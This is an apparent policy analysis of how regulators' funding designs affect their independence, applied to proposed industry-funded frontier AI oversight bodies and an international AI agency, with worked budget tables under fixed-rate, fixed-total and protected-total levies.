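When a legislature sets a regulator's budget for three or five years at a time, opponents have fewer chances to punish the regulator for an unwelcome decision. The regulator can also start an investigation knowing it will have the money to finish. A multi-year budget would have prevented most of the recent jumps in the SEC's transaction fee, because the agency would have known each year's collection target before the year began.

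A multi-year budget removes the yearly pressure on a regulator, but as each renewal approaches, officials may still avoid offending the people who will decide the next total. The budget has to be a fixed total, because a levy rate fixed for five years would let the regulator's income grow with the industry until the next review. A new legislature can usually reopen the budget before it expires, particularly in a fiscal crisis.

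### Reserves with a ceiling and compulsory refunds

A reserve lets a regulator keep working in a slump, but it also gives a regulator funded by a fixed-rate levy a reason to want a boom to fill it. A ceiling on the reserve limits this incentive if any income above the ceiling goes back to the firms, because growth stops adding to the regulator's funds once the reserve is full.

If the ceiling is too low, the reserve runs out. In the five-year boom-and-slump example, the hypothetical regulator fell $10 million short over two years, a total equal to half its normal annual income. Under Latvia's ceiling of 25% of fee revenue, it could have saved about $5 million, half the shortfall.

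Regulators may also hesitate to spend their reserves. In 2002, officials at the OCC and the OTS told the GAO that their agencies had become less willing to draw on reserves when revenue fell, and that agency heads had chosen to cut staff and expenses instead. Rules specifying when a regulator must use its reserve would help. A legislature can defeat the purpose of a reserve by blocking access to the money, as Congress did with the patent office's unspent fees.

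Compulsory refunds remove windfalls more directly. The PCAOB and the European Commission must deduct any surplus from later charges, whereas FINRA's board chooses whether to pay rebates. But a regulator that sets its own budget can avoid refunds by spending more, so they work best when an outside body sets the total. They also don't help the regulator in a bad year, unless the rules let it recover a deficit through later charges, as the Commission's do.

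### Limits on any one payer's share

Capping each payer's share of the budget reduces the regulator's dependence on its largest firm. In the hypothetical industry with sales of $10 billion, one firm accounts for half the sales and pays half of a fixed total of $20 million. If the law caps each payer's share at 25%, the large firm pays $5 million, or 0.1% of its sales, and the other firms together pay $15 million, or 0.3% of theirs.

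If the large firm left, the other firms' rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.4%, rather than doubling from 0.2% as it would without the limit. The regulator would therefore face fewer complaints for driving the firm out. But while the large firm stayed, the smaller firms would pay three times its rate. Taxpayers could cover the $5 million instead, which would keep the smaller firms' rate at 0.2%.

A limit on each payer's share of the budget doesn't reduce the influence a large firm has through lobbying or the number of people it employs. The limit also can't work in a very concentrated industry without public money. A 25% limit requires at least four payers, and OFHEO supervised only two firms. Large companies could try to evade the limit by splitting into subsidiaries, so the rule has to treat a corporate group as one payer.

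The limit also has to apply to the regulator's budget, not to the share of profit each firm pays. The EU caps each platform's fee at a share of its profit and charges the shortfall to other providers, which makes the Commission more dependent on the most profitable ones.

### Mixed public and industry money

If taxpayers supply half of the hypothetical regulator's $20 million and a fixed-rate levy supplies the other half, a safety rule that cuts industry sales by 5% costs the regulator $500,000 instead of $1 million. The regulator still gains from industry growth, though half as much, and it now depends on the legislature too. But two sources make it harder for either payer to cut off all its funding.

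When a regulator is funded by both the legislature and an industry levy, the legislature can undo the mixture without changing the law, by reducing its contribution whenever the levy brings in more. Baicker and Jacobson found that American local governments similarly reduced their funding for police when police seizures rose.

Public money is harder to withdraw quietly if it pays for named tasks. The NRC's taxpayer share, about 16% of its budget, works this way. A legislature could fund inspections of an industry's largest firm the same way, so that the inspectors don't depend on the firm's fees.

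### The cost of full separation

The more completely a legislature separates a regulator's budget from the size of its industry, the more likely the regulator is to fall behind when the industry grows. If the hypothetical industry grew by 30% a year above inflation for five years, its sales would rise from $10 billion to $37 billion in real terms. A budget that rose only with inflation would stay at $20 million in real terms, falling from 0.2% of sales to 0.05%. If the regulator's work grew as fast as sales, it could then do about a quarter of that work.

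In practice, regulators' budgets also lag behind the growth of their industries. The average daily value of trades subject to the SEC's fee rose from $268 billion in April 2015 to $988 billion in December 2025. In fiscal 2026 the SEC expected trading to be about 29% higher than the year before, while its appropriation fell by 2%. The value of trades exaggerates the growth in the SEC's work, because higher share prices raise that value without giving the agency more to supervise. The GAO's comparison of staff with workload in the 1990s is better evidence that the SEC fell behind. The International Atomic Energy Agency has faced a similar problem with a nearly flat budget.

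Full separation can also bias a regulator against growth. When every new firm adds work but no money, officials have a reason to approve applications slowly, discourage newcomers or stop looking closely at the firms they already supervise. An underfunded regulator may be as lenient as one that wants its industry to grow, because it can't investigate suspected violations.

A budget could instead follow the regulator's workload, such as the number of applications, inspections and serious incidents it has to handle. This restores some of the link to industry growth. A regulator that chose its own measures could also inflate them, so an outside body would have to choose the measures and set the total. In 2002 the GAO found that the SEC based its budget requests on the previous year's appropriation instead of estimating what its mission required. The GAO argued that the SEC should make such an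 estimate however Congress funded it. If the estimate were published, the public could at least see how far a fixed budget had fallen behind the agency's needs.

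## Proposals for AI oversight bodies paid for by AI companies

In 2026 AI executives and US officials proposed several plans under which the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models, would pay for its oversight. Many of the plans copy FINRA. The best known don't specify what the fees would be based on or who would set the total, which largely determine whether the overseer would have a stake in the industry's growth. Two more detailed designs address both points. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a charge on the companies that supply computing power. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common fund to pay for independent tests of AI systems.

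### The FINRA-style plans

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a US standards body under federal oversight. Its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", so that it could afford top technical staff and the computing power for large-scale tests. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Independent experts would hold most of the board's seats, according to TechCentral. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

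The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, expected the White House to like that the companies, not taxpayers, would pay.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and that it was unclear how the regulator would be funded. A draft executive order to create a body with federal oversight then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributed this to a lack of support inside the administration.

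The three companies then went ahead without the government. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 and that the government would not oversee it. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. 李's Chinese summary of the report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the group had not decided who could join or whether the body would run tests itself, but gives no funding terms.

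A body without legal powers cannot impose a levy, so it has to rely on contributions, which members can delay or stop, as the American accounting profession did in 2000. The three founders would probably supply most of the money at first, so any one of them could seriously damage the body by leaving.

### Bills and laws since the summer

On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a FINRA-style body among the ideas suggested. Bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits or tests before release, but none has become law, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Under one of them, the FRONTIER AI Act, organisations licensed through the Commerce Department would assess large developers every six months. In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal safety standards and independent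 audits. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes six parts of her framework but mentions no source of funding.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to undergo an annual audit by independent auditors they hire. California passed a law in September that lets a state agency approve organisations that verify AI systems, but developers don't have to use one.

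Anthropic privately shared a draft federal bill with lawmakers, and it leaked. The bill would have evaluators under the Commerce Department judge whether a model was dangerous enough to halt, and AI companies could end up paying those evaluators, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

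Australia announced on 10 November that it would create a regulator to enforce mandatory safety rules on frontier AI companies. The law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), doesn't mention who would pay for the regulator.

| Plan | Who would pay | Tariff base | Who would set the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly the industry | Not specified | Not specified |
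| The plan Bessent helped develop | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | No terms reported | No terms reported | No terms reported |
| Illinois audits | Each developer, for its own audit | None | No common total |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Possibly the developers | Not reported | Not reported |
| Thomas | Compute providers, who would pass on the cost | Compute spending | The new body, with a federal supervisor's approval and within legal limits |
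| Kalkar and colleagues | Developers at first, later also companies that use AI | Expected evaluation work, on a sliding scale | A public body would approve the budget and fees |

### A charge on compute providers

Thomas wants Congress to create a self-regulatory organization for developers of frontier models. Anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) would have to join, a threshold that only a handful of models now pass. A majority of the board would have no material business ties to members. A federal supervisor, built from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would approve the organization's rules and budget.

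Companies that supply computing power, rather than AI developers, would fund the organization directly. Thomas expects these providers to raise their prices, so everyone who runs AI on American infrastructure would contribute, including users of foreign and openly released models, and no single developer would have much leverage over the budget. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a hundred would cost $100 million before the organization bought any computing power for tests.

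The law would set a lower and an upper limit on the charge as a percentage of compute spending. If *Y* is compute spending, *B* the budget, and *a* and *b* the two limits, then

aY ≤ B ≤ bY

Thomas proposes no figures for the limits. The table assumes 0.1% and 0.3%, and an organization whose necessary work costs $200 million a year.

| Compute spending | Lowest budget allowed | Highest budget allowed | Actual budget |
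|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $600 million | $200 million |
| $400 billion | $400 million | $1,200 million | $400 million |

Between the limits, the charge works like a fixed-total levy, and at either limit it becomes a fixed-rate levy. If spending were $400 billion, a safety rule that cut it by 10% would cost the organization $40 million, but at $100 billion the same rule would cost the organization nothing. In the slump in the first row, the upper limit would leave the organization $50 million short.

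Thomas intends the limits to prevent both underfunding and unchecked growth, but a lower limit tied to compute spending could cause unchecked growth if the industry expanded quickly. Officials would also know that a larger industry would let them ask for more money, because the upper limit rises with spending. Congress could avoid both effects by setting the limits in dollars and adjusting them for inflation, but the organization would then risk falling behind its work, as the SEC did in the 1990s. A lower limit in dollars and an upper limit tied to compute spending might be a reasonable compromise, since the budget could grow with the industry but only if the supervisor approved each increase.

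The charge also needs a definition of a compute provider. If it covered only computing power sold to other companies, a developer with its own data centres would not pay it. If it also covered a company's own use, the largest developers would again be among the largest payers. Google, for example, develops frontier models and sells cloud computing. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Anthropic's largest investors, suppliers and customers include Big Tech companies, so some compute providers would have a direct interest in how strictly the organization treated a particular developer. The charge would reduce developers' leverage but could transfer some of it to a few cloud companies.

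### A pooled fund for independent evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues start from a different institution, the independent verification organization. This is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Several such organizations would compete for work, and a public oversight body would decide which ones qualify.

Developers now mostly choose and pay their own outside evaluators, or invite them in on terms the developers control. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to employees', but disputes over publishing the findings soon followed. Under the proposed system, companies would have to pay into a common fund in advance. An administrator would choose and pay the evaluator for each job. The administrator would be part of the oversight body but have its own governance, which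 would exclude companies and evaluators.

Each company's fee would depend on how much work its systems were likely to create, taking into account its model families, major changes to them and the complexity of the tests. The fund would have five accounts.

| Account | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Evaluations and later monitoring |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, extra reviews and responses to incidents |
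| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, reusable test methods and other time-limited grants |
| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across many evaluations |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, financial audits and appeals |

Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block work paid for from the reserve. Without that rule, a company could agree to one test and then refuse to fund the repeat that might expose its faults. The design doesn't set the size of each account, so in a tight year the administrator might be tempted to cut the reserve because it pays for work nobody has scheduled.

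An evaluation would then proceed as follows:

1. Qualified organizations submit a plan for the evaluation, with their price.
2. A committee whose members serve fixed terms checks their expertise, staffing and security, and compares prices only among those that pass.
3. If several are suitable, the work goes to one of them by rotation or competition.
4. The company may object because of a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it cannot pick a replacement.
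5. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages, such as collecting the data and submitting the final assessment.

The evaluator would earn the same however many faults it found. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't reward favourable ones with more work. It would, however, consider the oversight body's reviews of the quality of earlier evaluations.

These rules remove much of an individual evaluator's reason to be lenient. Evaluators as a group would still gain if the law required more evaluations, much as a regulator that bills by the hour gains from longer reviews. Kalkar and colleagues partly address this by having lawmakers decide which systems need an independent evaluation. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their field would benefit from guaranteed funding. The proposed scope of required evaluations should therefore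 be examined carefully, though their interest in the funding doesn't weaken their case for separating payment from the choice of evaluator.

The fund's compulsory fees follow the PCAOB's model, but the PCAOB's payers are further removed from its decisions. Listed companies pay the PCAOB to supervise their auditors, whereas AI developers would pay the fund to examine their own products and would care a great deal about the findings. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, each would also supply a large share of the money. Compulsory payment in advance and a reserve would stop a developer from cutting off the fund during a dispute, but the developer could still lobby the public body that approves the fund's budget to reduce it the following year.

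### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to rate generously. They gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors who relied on those ratings lost money when the housing market collapsed.

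Kalkar and colleagues use this history to argue against letting developers choose their evaluators. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy apply it to FINRA-style plans as well. They call the credit rating model the closest analogy to companies funding their own evaluators.

The comparison with the banks, which paid the agencies and could choose between them, fits some plans much better than others. It appears to fit the Illinois audits, because each developer will hire its own auditor. Under Kalkar and colleagues' fund, developers would still pay but could not choose who oversees them. They also could not switch away from a single compulsory regulator like the one Thomas proposes, so it would not lose a customer over an unwelcome decision. That regulator would be more like the OTS, which depended on a few large payers, although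 Washington Mutual could have left the OTS by changing its charter. The comparison is harder to judge for the Standards Authority. A member unhappy with its standards could leave, but whether leaving would harm the company depends on whether customers or governments come to insist on membership.

Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that a board with a majority of public members solves the problem. FINRA has such a board, but they describe a "composition drift" in which public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

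### The precedent of drug fees

Kalkar and colleagues cite the US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 as an established model. Under it, pharmaceutical companies pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and the agency decides whether each drug is safe enough to sell. To support charging developers, Kalkar and colleagues also draw on the economic argument that companies that do risky things know more about the risks than anyone else, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing them.

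The precedent supports charging companies for a review whose outcome they do not control, but it is weaker support for the rest of the proposed fund. The drug agency is a public body, and a company cannot turn to another agency for approval to sell its product in the American market. Under the proposal, private organizations would compete for contracts to evaluate AI models. They would also have to repeat their evaluations more often, since Kalkar and colleagues want a new review whenever a developer updates a model.

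Companies that pay for review before sale have a reason to ask for a deadline in return, because they lose sales while they wait. Hassabis's plan already limits review to 30 days. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded very short turnaround times from evaluators, which made confident assessments difficult. An evaluator who finds something odd on day 28 would be under pressure to ignore it, much like an NRC reviewer nearing the new cap on billable hours. The fund's reserve could pay for more testing, but someone would also need the power to delay the release.

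### Industry money and the standards themselves

Nguyen and colleagues divide AI oversight into writing the specifications for what counts as safe, building shared testing tools, and carrying out the evaluations. They propose that only neutral, non-industry money pay for the specifications. AI companies could pay for the testing tools, for example through MLCommons, an AI engineering body. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations, perhaps pairing the security expertise of RAND, a research institute, with a civil rights group's knowledge.

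This separation addresses a bias that the pooled fund mostly doesn't. A company that helps pay for the standards may not need a lenient evaluator, because it can press for a standard that its models already meet. It could also favour one that would be expensive for its rivals to meet. But the researchers don't say where the neutral money would come from. If it came from Congress, the standards would depend on annual budget votes. Donations would have to come from people without large AI investments, which might exclude some of the most likely donors.

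A compulsory levy with a fixed total, like the fee that pays for American accounting standards, could fund AI standards without letting any developer withhold its money. Developers could still lobby whoever set the total.

Nguyen and colleagues also propose that developers sign multi-year agreements covering both their payments and access to their models, including models they use only internally. Without such an agreement, a developer could keep paying a regulator while showing it very little. Even a well-designed levy from Congress wouldn't prevent this unless the law also required access.

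### What the law has to supply

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it depends on nearly a century of federal securities law and the SEC's supervision. They quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who wrote that "self-regulation can be a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but cannot replace it. They also cite Better Markets, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC behind it. Frontier AI has no comparable federal law, so an AI version of FINRA would have little to enforce except its own members' standards. Around the start of December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the companies' voluntary measures were not enough and that only a law could make everyone comply, according to El Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

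The Constitution limits how much power such a law could give a private body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, which the D.C. Circuit applied to FINRA in the Alpine case, the body's rules can't take effect without government approval. Thomas adds that some courts have suggested the government supervisor must also be able to edit the rules, and that giving the private body exclusive power to enforce them would raise the same problem. His proposal therefore gives the supervisor a veto over rules, its own enforcement powers and the right to act when the private body does not.

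These powers make the body easier to defend in court but more exposed to politics. Thomas expects any supervising agency to follow the president's wishes, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He relies on the private board for independence, and would let only the board remove its members. Courts might not accept that restriction. The Supreme Court struck down the PCAOB members' protection from dismissal in 2010, while Judge Howell treated FINRA as a private body whose officers need no presidential appointment. Thomas's organization would have features of both, because Congress would create it by statute but developers would elect some of its board.

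The supervisor would also approve the budget and could cut it, as the SEC has cut the PCAOB's. Thomas's lower limit on the charge would restrict such cuts. In the earlier example, with compute spending of $100 billion, a hostile supervisor could cut the $200 million budget to $100 million but no further. A lower limit set in dollars would provide the same protection without making the organization's income depend on the industry's growth.

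## An international AI agency under three levy designs

A national regulator can charge only the companies its laws reach, yet an AI model built in one country can do harm in any other. This is the main argument for an international agency, but such an agency could not tax companies itself. Governments would have to agree by treaty to charge the AI companies on their territory and pass the money on, or pay dues from their own budgets. In both cases the countries where the companies are based would control most of the money, whichever levy the treaty set.

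### Costs and funding in the existing proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. A commission would build expert consensus on AI's risks, and a governance organization would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A collaborative would widen access to advanced AI, and a research project would work on safety. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) uses the budgets of 20 existing international organizations to estimate what such functions would cost.

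| Function | Estimated cost per year | Closest body in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Coordinating policy | $50 million to $500 million | none |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion | none |
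| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion | AI Safety Project |
| Sharing AI's benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The top of each range is ten times the bottom, and Curl calls existing budgets imperfect guides. He also doubts that money is the main obstacle to creating an agency that enforces standards. American, Dutch and Japanese companies dominate the supply of AI hardware, so those countries have little reason to give up control when they and a few allies can write the rules themselves.

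His five principles for funding an agency are:

- Members' dues should reflect what they gain from the agency. The International Maritime Organization charges countries by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade.
- The agency should be flexible with members that can't pay and able to penalise those that won't. CERN, the European physics laboratory, suspended Greece's fees during its debt crisis.
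- The agency's core work should survive the withdrawal of every voluntary contribution. Such contributions supply over 75% of the World Health Organization's budget, and some observers thought it was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency for fear of losing China's.
- Formal rules should govern gifts that donors reserve for particular projects, for example by capping any one donor's share.
- The agency should earn some of its own money. Auditing about 45 companies for roughly $200,000 each would bring in about $10 million a year.

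Under the first principle, the agency could divide a fixed total among countries according to the size of their AI industries, so the countries with the most AI companies would pay the most. Curl suggests separating votes from payments, as CERN does by giving each member one vote, but a large payer with only one vote can still pay late.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models his agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. It would develop standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance, and promote research and access. As part of the third task, it would have a duty to "accelerate and enlarge" AI's contribution to peace, health and prosperity. His five-phase plan for building the agency gives no budget. Even if the agency's income were fixed, its mandate could bias it towards growth,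 as with the FCA since 2023.

China signed the founding agreement of the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). On 6 November, Xinhua published China's decision to ratify it, and Yicai reported that China was the first of the 38 founding members to do so. The agreement creates a Council and a Secretariat (Magliveras 2026). But little is known about the organization's funding, according to Veronika Blablová's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, published by CEIAS. If China, as host and founder, paid most of the cost, the organization would depend on a government whose own companies build frontier models.

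### The IAEA and the danger of a frozen budget

Governments can also underfund an agency. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion piece, recounts that a group of large Western contributors began to impose "zero real growth" on the UN system in the 1980s, which let budgets rise only with inflation. The policy later became "zero nominal growth", which froze budgets in cash terms. At 2.5% inflation, a $100 million budget frozen for twenty years would be worth $61 million in the original money.

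The IAEA's work has meanwhile become much broader. Belfield notes that its first safeguards guidelines, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. Now about 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks each year, and the agency assesses whether some 180 countries are keeping their promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Since the start of the war in Ukraine, it has also stationed staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant and published more than 360 reports on conditions there. These figures make it hard to argue that the agency's workload stayed constant along with its budget, though they don't measure how much work it has had to leave undone.

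The IAEA also has trouble collecting the money its members have agreed to pay. The United States and China supply 45% of its budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times. In June 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. A member can lose its vote only once it is more than two years behind on its payments.

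Richer IAEA members already cover part of what others don't pay. The IAEA's *2025 年成员国经常预算会费分摊比额表* (2024) derives each country's dues from the scale used by the UN, then reduces what 121 members pay for safeguards and charges 32 others more to cover the gap. This works as long as those 32 pay on time. Most leading AI developers are based in the United States or China, so an AI agency would probably depend on those two governments.

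### Three designs, one set of revenues

The comparison below uses the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which was reportedly about $29 billion at the end of 2025 and about $105 billion by August 2026. These unaudited figures are annualized from a recent period's revenue, so they overstate what a fast-growing company would pay under a levy on last year's sales. A real levy would also cover Google and other developers, whose AI revenue is harder to separate from the rest of their business.

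Under the first design, the agency receives 0.1% of revenue. Under the second, member governments set a total of $100 million and divide it among the companies in proportion to revenue. The third, called the protected total here, starts from the same $100 million and adds three of the safeguards discussed earlier:

- The members cannot cut the budget below a floor of $80 million, which rises with inflation.
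- The agency starts with a reserve of $50 million.
- No company pays more than 25% of the budget, and governments cover whatever this limit leaves uncollected.

With only two companies, the 25% limit caps the industry's share at $50 million, and governments pay the rest. The last three rows of the table show possible changes over the year after August 2026.

| Situation | Combined revenue | Fixed rate: agency's income | Fixed total: rate on revenue | Protected total: companies' rate on revenue |
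|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $29 billion | $29 million | 0.34% | 0.17% |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | $105 million | 0.095% | 0.048% |
| Boom: revenue doubles | $210 billion | $210 million | 0.048% | 0.024% |
| Slump: revenue halves | $52.5 billion | $52.5 million | 0.19% | 0.095% |
| Slowdown: revenue grows by only 20% | $126 billion | $126 million | 0.079% | 0.040% |

With a fixed rate, the agency's income would depend heavily on when governments set the rate. If they had set it at the end of 2025 to raise $100 million a year, it would have been 0.34%. By August 2026, the same rate would have raised about $362 million a year, a 3.6-fold increase in about eight months and faster growth than the agency could sensibly match by hiring.

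In the slump, the agency loses half its income if it is funded by a fixed rate. An AI accident could cause such a slump, and the agency would then have the most to investigate. Under the fixed total, the companies' rate doubles, and the design would not stop governments from cutting the budget if the companies persuaded them to. Under the protected total, governments could cut the budget by only $20 million a year, and the reserve would cover that gap for two and a half years.

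In the boom, the agency would still have only $100 million under either fixed total, though it would oversee an industry twice the size. The floor would not raise that amount.

### A slowdown that the agency recommends

Suppose the agency concludes that developers should stop training more powerful models for a year, and governments enforce this. Companies keep selling their existing models, but their revenue grows by 20% instead of doubling. With the fixed-rate levy, the agency receives $126 million instead of $210 million, so its advice costs it 40% of the income it could have expected. If the levy raised a fixed total instead, the advice would not reduce the agency's income.

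Under a fixed-rate levy, the agency would have a financial interest in a decision only if it slowed the whole industry. If the agency halted one company, most of that company's customers would move to rivals, who would pay the levy on the business they gained, much as an expelled broker's customers would move to other brokers at FINRA. A fixed rate would therefore do the least harm to decisions about individual companies and the most to a recommendation for a general pause, which would be among the most important decisions an international agency could make.

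The $84 million might have little influence on officials, because in the example the agency still grows by 20%, nobody loses a job, and people usually mind losing money they have more than missing out on money they never received. It might have more influence if the agency had already hired staff for the boom, because it would then have to dismiss them. The US patent office faced a similar problem in 2009, when it had to halt overtime and hiring because it had planned for growth. Officials could also persuade themselves that the evidence was not yet strong enough, and outsiders could not easily prove that the budget had affected their judgement.

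A pause would also give the agency more to do, because it would have to check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model. In one method Belfield describes, an inspector sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors might also visit data centres to check the chips for tampering. The fixed-rate levy would bring in less than expected in the year when these checks mattered most.

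### Revenue or computing power as the base

The levy could be based on computing power instead of revenue, as Thomas proposes for a US regulator. A pause would then reduce the agency's income sooner. A hypothetical industry might spend $100 billion a year on computing, with $60 billion going to training and research and $40 billion to running models for customers. A levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million. If all training and research stopped, this levy would raise only $40 million, while a levy on revenue would raise as much as before until customers began to leave.

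The size and speed of the fall depend on what counts as computing power. Revenue from a levy on the computing that companies use would fall on the day training stopped, unless they switched the idle chips to serving customers. Revenue from a levy on what they spend on computing would fall more slowly, because many would still owe money under long contracts with data centres. A short pause would hardly affect revenue from a levy on the chips they own, though a long one would discourage them from buying more.

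Charging a set price per operation would create a different problem, because revenue would grow with the computing used. Belfield points out that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2, and cites an estimate that another jump of that size is possible by 2030. A price that raised $10,000 from a training run on GPT-4's scale would raise $100 million from a run 10,000 times larger. Officials would have to keep lowering the price, and each time they would have a financial reason to lower it too little.

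When the total is fixed, the choice of base affects how companies split it. If the levy is charged on compute and two companies each spend $50 billion on computing, each pays half of the $100 million. If one stops $30 billion of training, it accounts for $20 billion of the remaining $70 billion, and its bill drops from $50 million to about $29 million. The company that keeps training pays the difference. A compute base would slightly reward caution, while a revenue base would not change either bill at first. The reward is tiny compared with what a company might lose by falling behind, so it is a weak argument for charging by compute. The case for revenue is stronger if the rate is fixed, because the agency's income would not fall as soon as it recommended a pause.

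Control over access to chips could increase the agency's financial interest. Belfield proposes that only countries whose regulation meets the agency's standards should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Under a fixed-rate levy on computing power, the agency would lose the levy on every chip that a refused country would have bought. While chips are scarce, other buyers would probably take them and the agency would lose little, but in a glut it could lose a good deal.

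### Few payers, and governments that host them

Belfield expects frontier regulation to concern five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and the example above has only two. If those two were the same size, each would pay half the levy, far more than Washington Mutual's share of the OTS's budget.

A levy on revenue, unlike one on profit, would charge developers that lose money. But a company that relies on investors to cover its losses can fail quickly when those investors lose confidence. If one of the two equal companies failed and its customers did not move to the other, the fixed rate would bring in half as much. Under the plain fixed total, the survivor's bill would double to $100 million. Under the protected total, the survivor would still pay $25 million, and governments would have to find $75 million instead of $50 million.

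The 25% limit applies to each company separately, but one government could be responsible for collecting from both. If that government also owed a quarter of the budget itself, it would control $75 million of the agency's $100 million. The agency's $50 million reserve would last eight months if the government withheld all of that money. Under a rule like the IAEA's, the government would keep its vote for more than two years. An international levy therefore also needs a limit on how much of the budget comes through any one country, and other members would have to cover the remainder.

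Penalties for late payment would also be weak against the governments that matter most. Curl suggests suspending access to benefits such as scientific reports, model evaluations or computing resources. A poor country might pay promptly to keep these, but a country with leading AI companies and its own testing institute would have little need for them. Threatening to withhold advanced chips would not work against the United States either, since its companies design many of them.

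The companies would lobby the same governments that vote on the agency's budget. A host government might hold the budget down to protect its companies from inspection, or support a larger one so that the agency could inspect a rival country's companies. It might also want the industry to grow for the tax revenue and military advantage, neither of which depends on how the agency is funded. If a treaty set a fixed-rate levy, the agency would not need an annual budget vote, though a government could still refuse to pass on the money.

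### Whether the agency's income should grow

The best argument for a fixed rate is that it would protect the agency's budget from an annual vote. The governments that restrained the UN's budgets for decades would probably restrain an AI agency's too. The agency would need enough money to compete with AI companies for engineers and to get computing power for testing their models. If a fixed rate raised that much, it might be acceptable even though it would give the agency a stake in the industry's growth.

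The strength of this argument depends on whether the agency's work grows with revenue. If a company doubles its subscribers without changing its model, there is little new to test. But a new model with few customers and dangerous skills would need a lot of testing and earn the agency almost nothing. Belfield also expects only a few companies to train frontier models, once or twice a year, so the number of models to examine could stay small while sales multiplied.

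The agency's work could also grow faster than revenue. Ho and colleagues warn that rapid progress would make it hard to keep standards current. They cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for $1 million in four years. Many more organizations could then afford to build such a model, including some that sell nothing and would pay no levy on revenue.

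The agency's budget could instead depend on its tasks. Suppose that it received a base of $40 million, plus $4 million for each frontier model it had to assess and $1 million for each data centre it had to inspect, and that these sums matched its costs.

| Situation | Models assessed | Data centres inspected | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 10 | 20 | $100 million |
| Rapid progress | 20 | 40 | $160 million |
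| Pause in training | 2 | 50 | $98 million |

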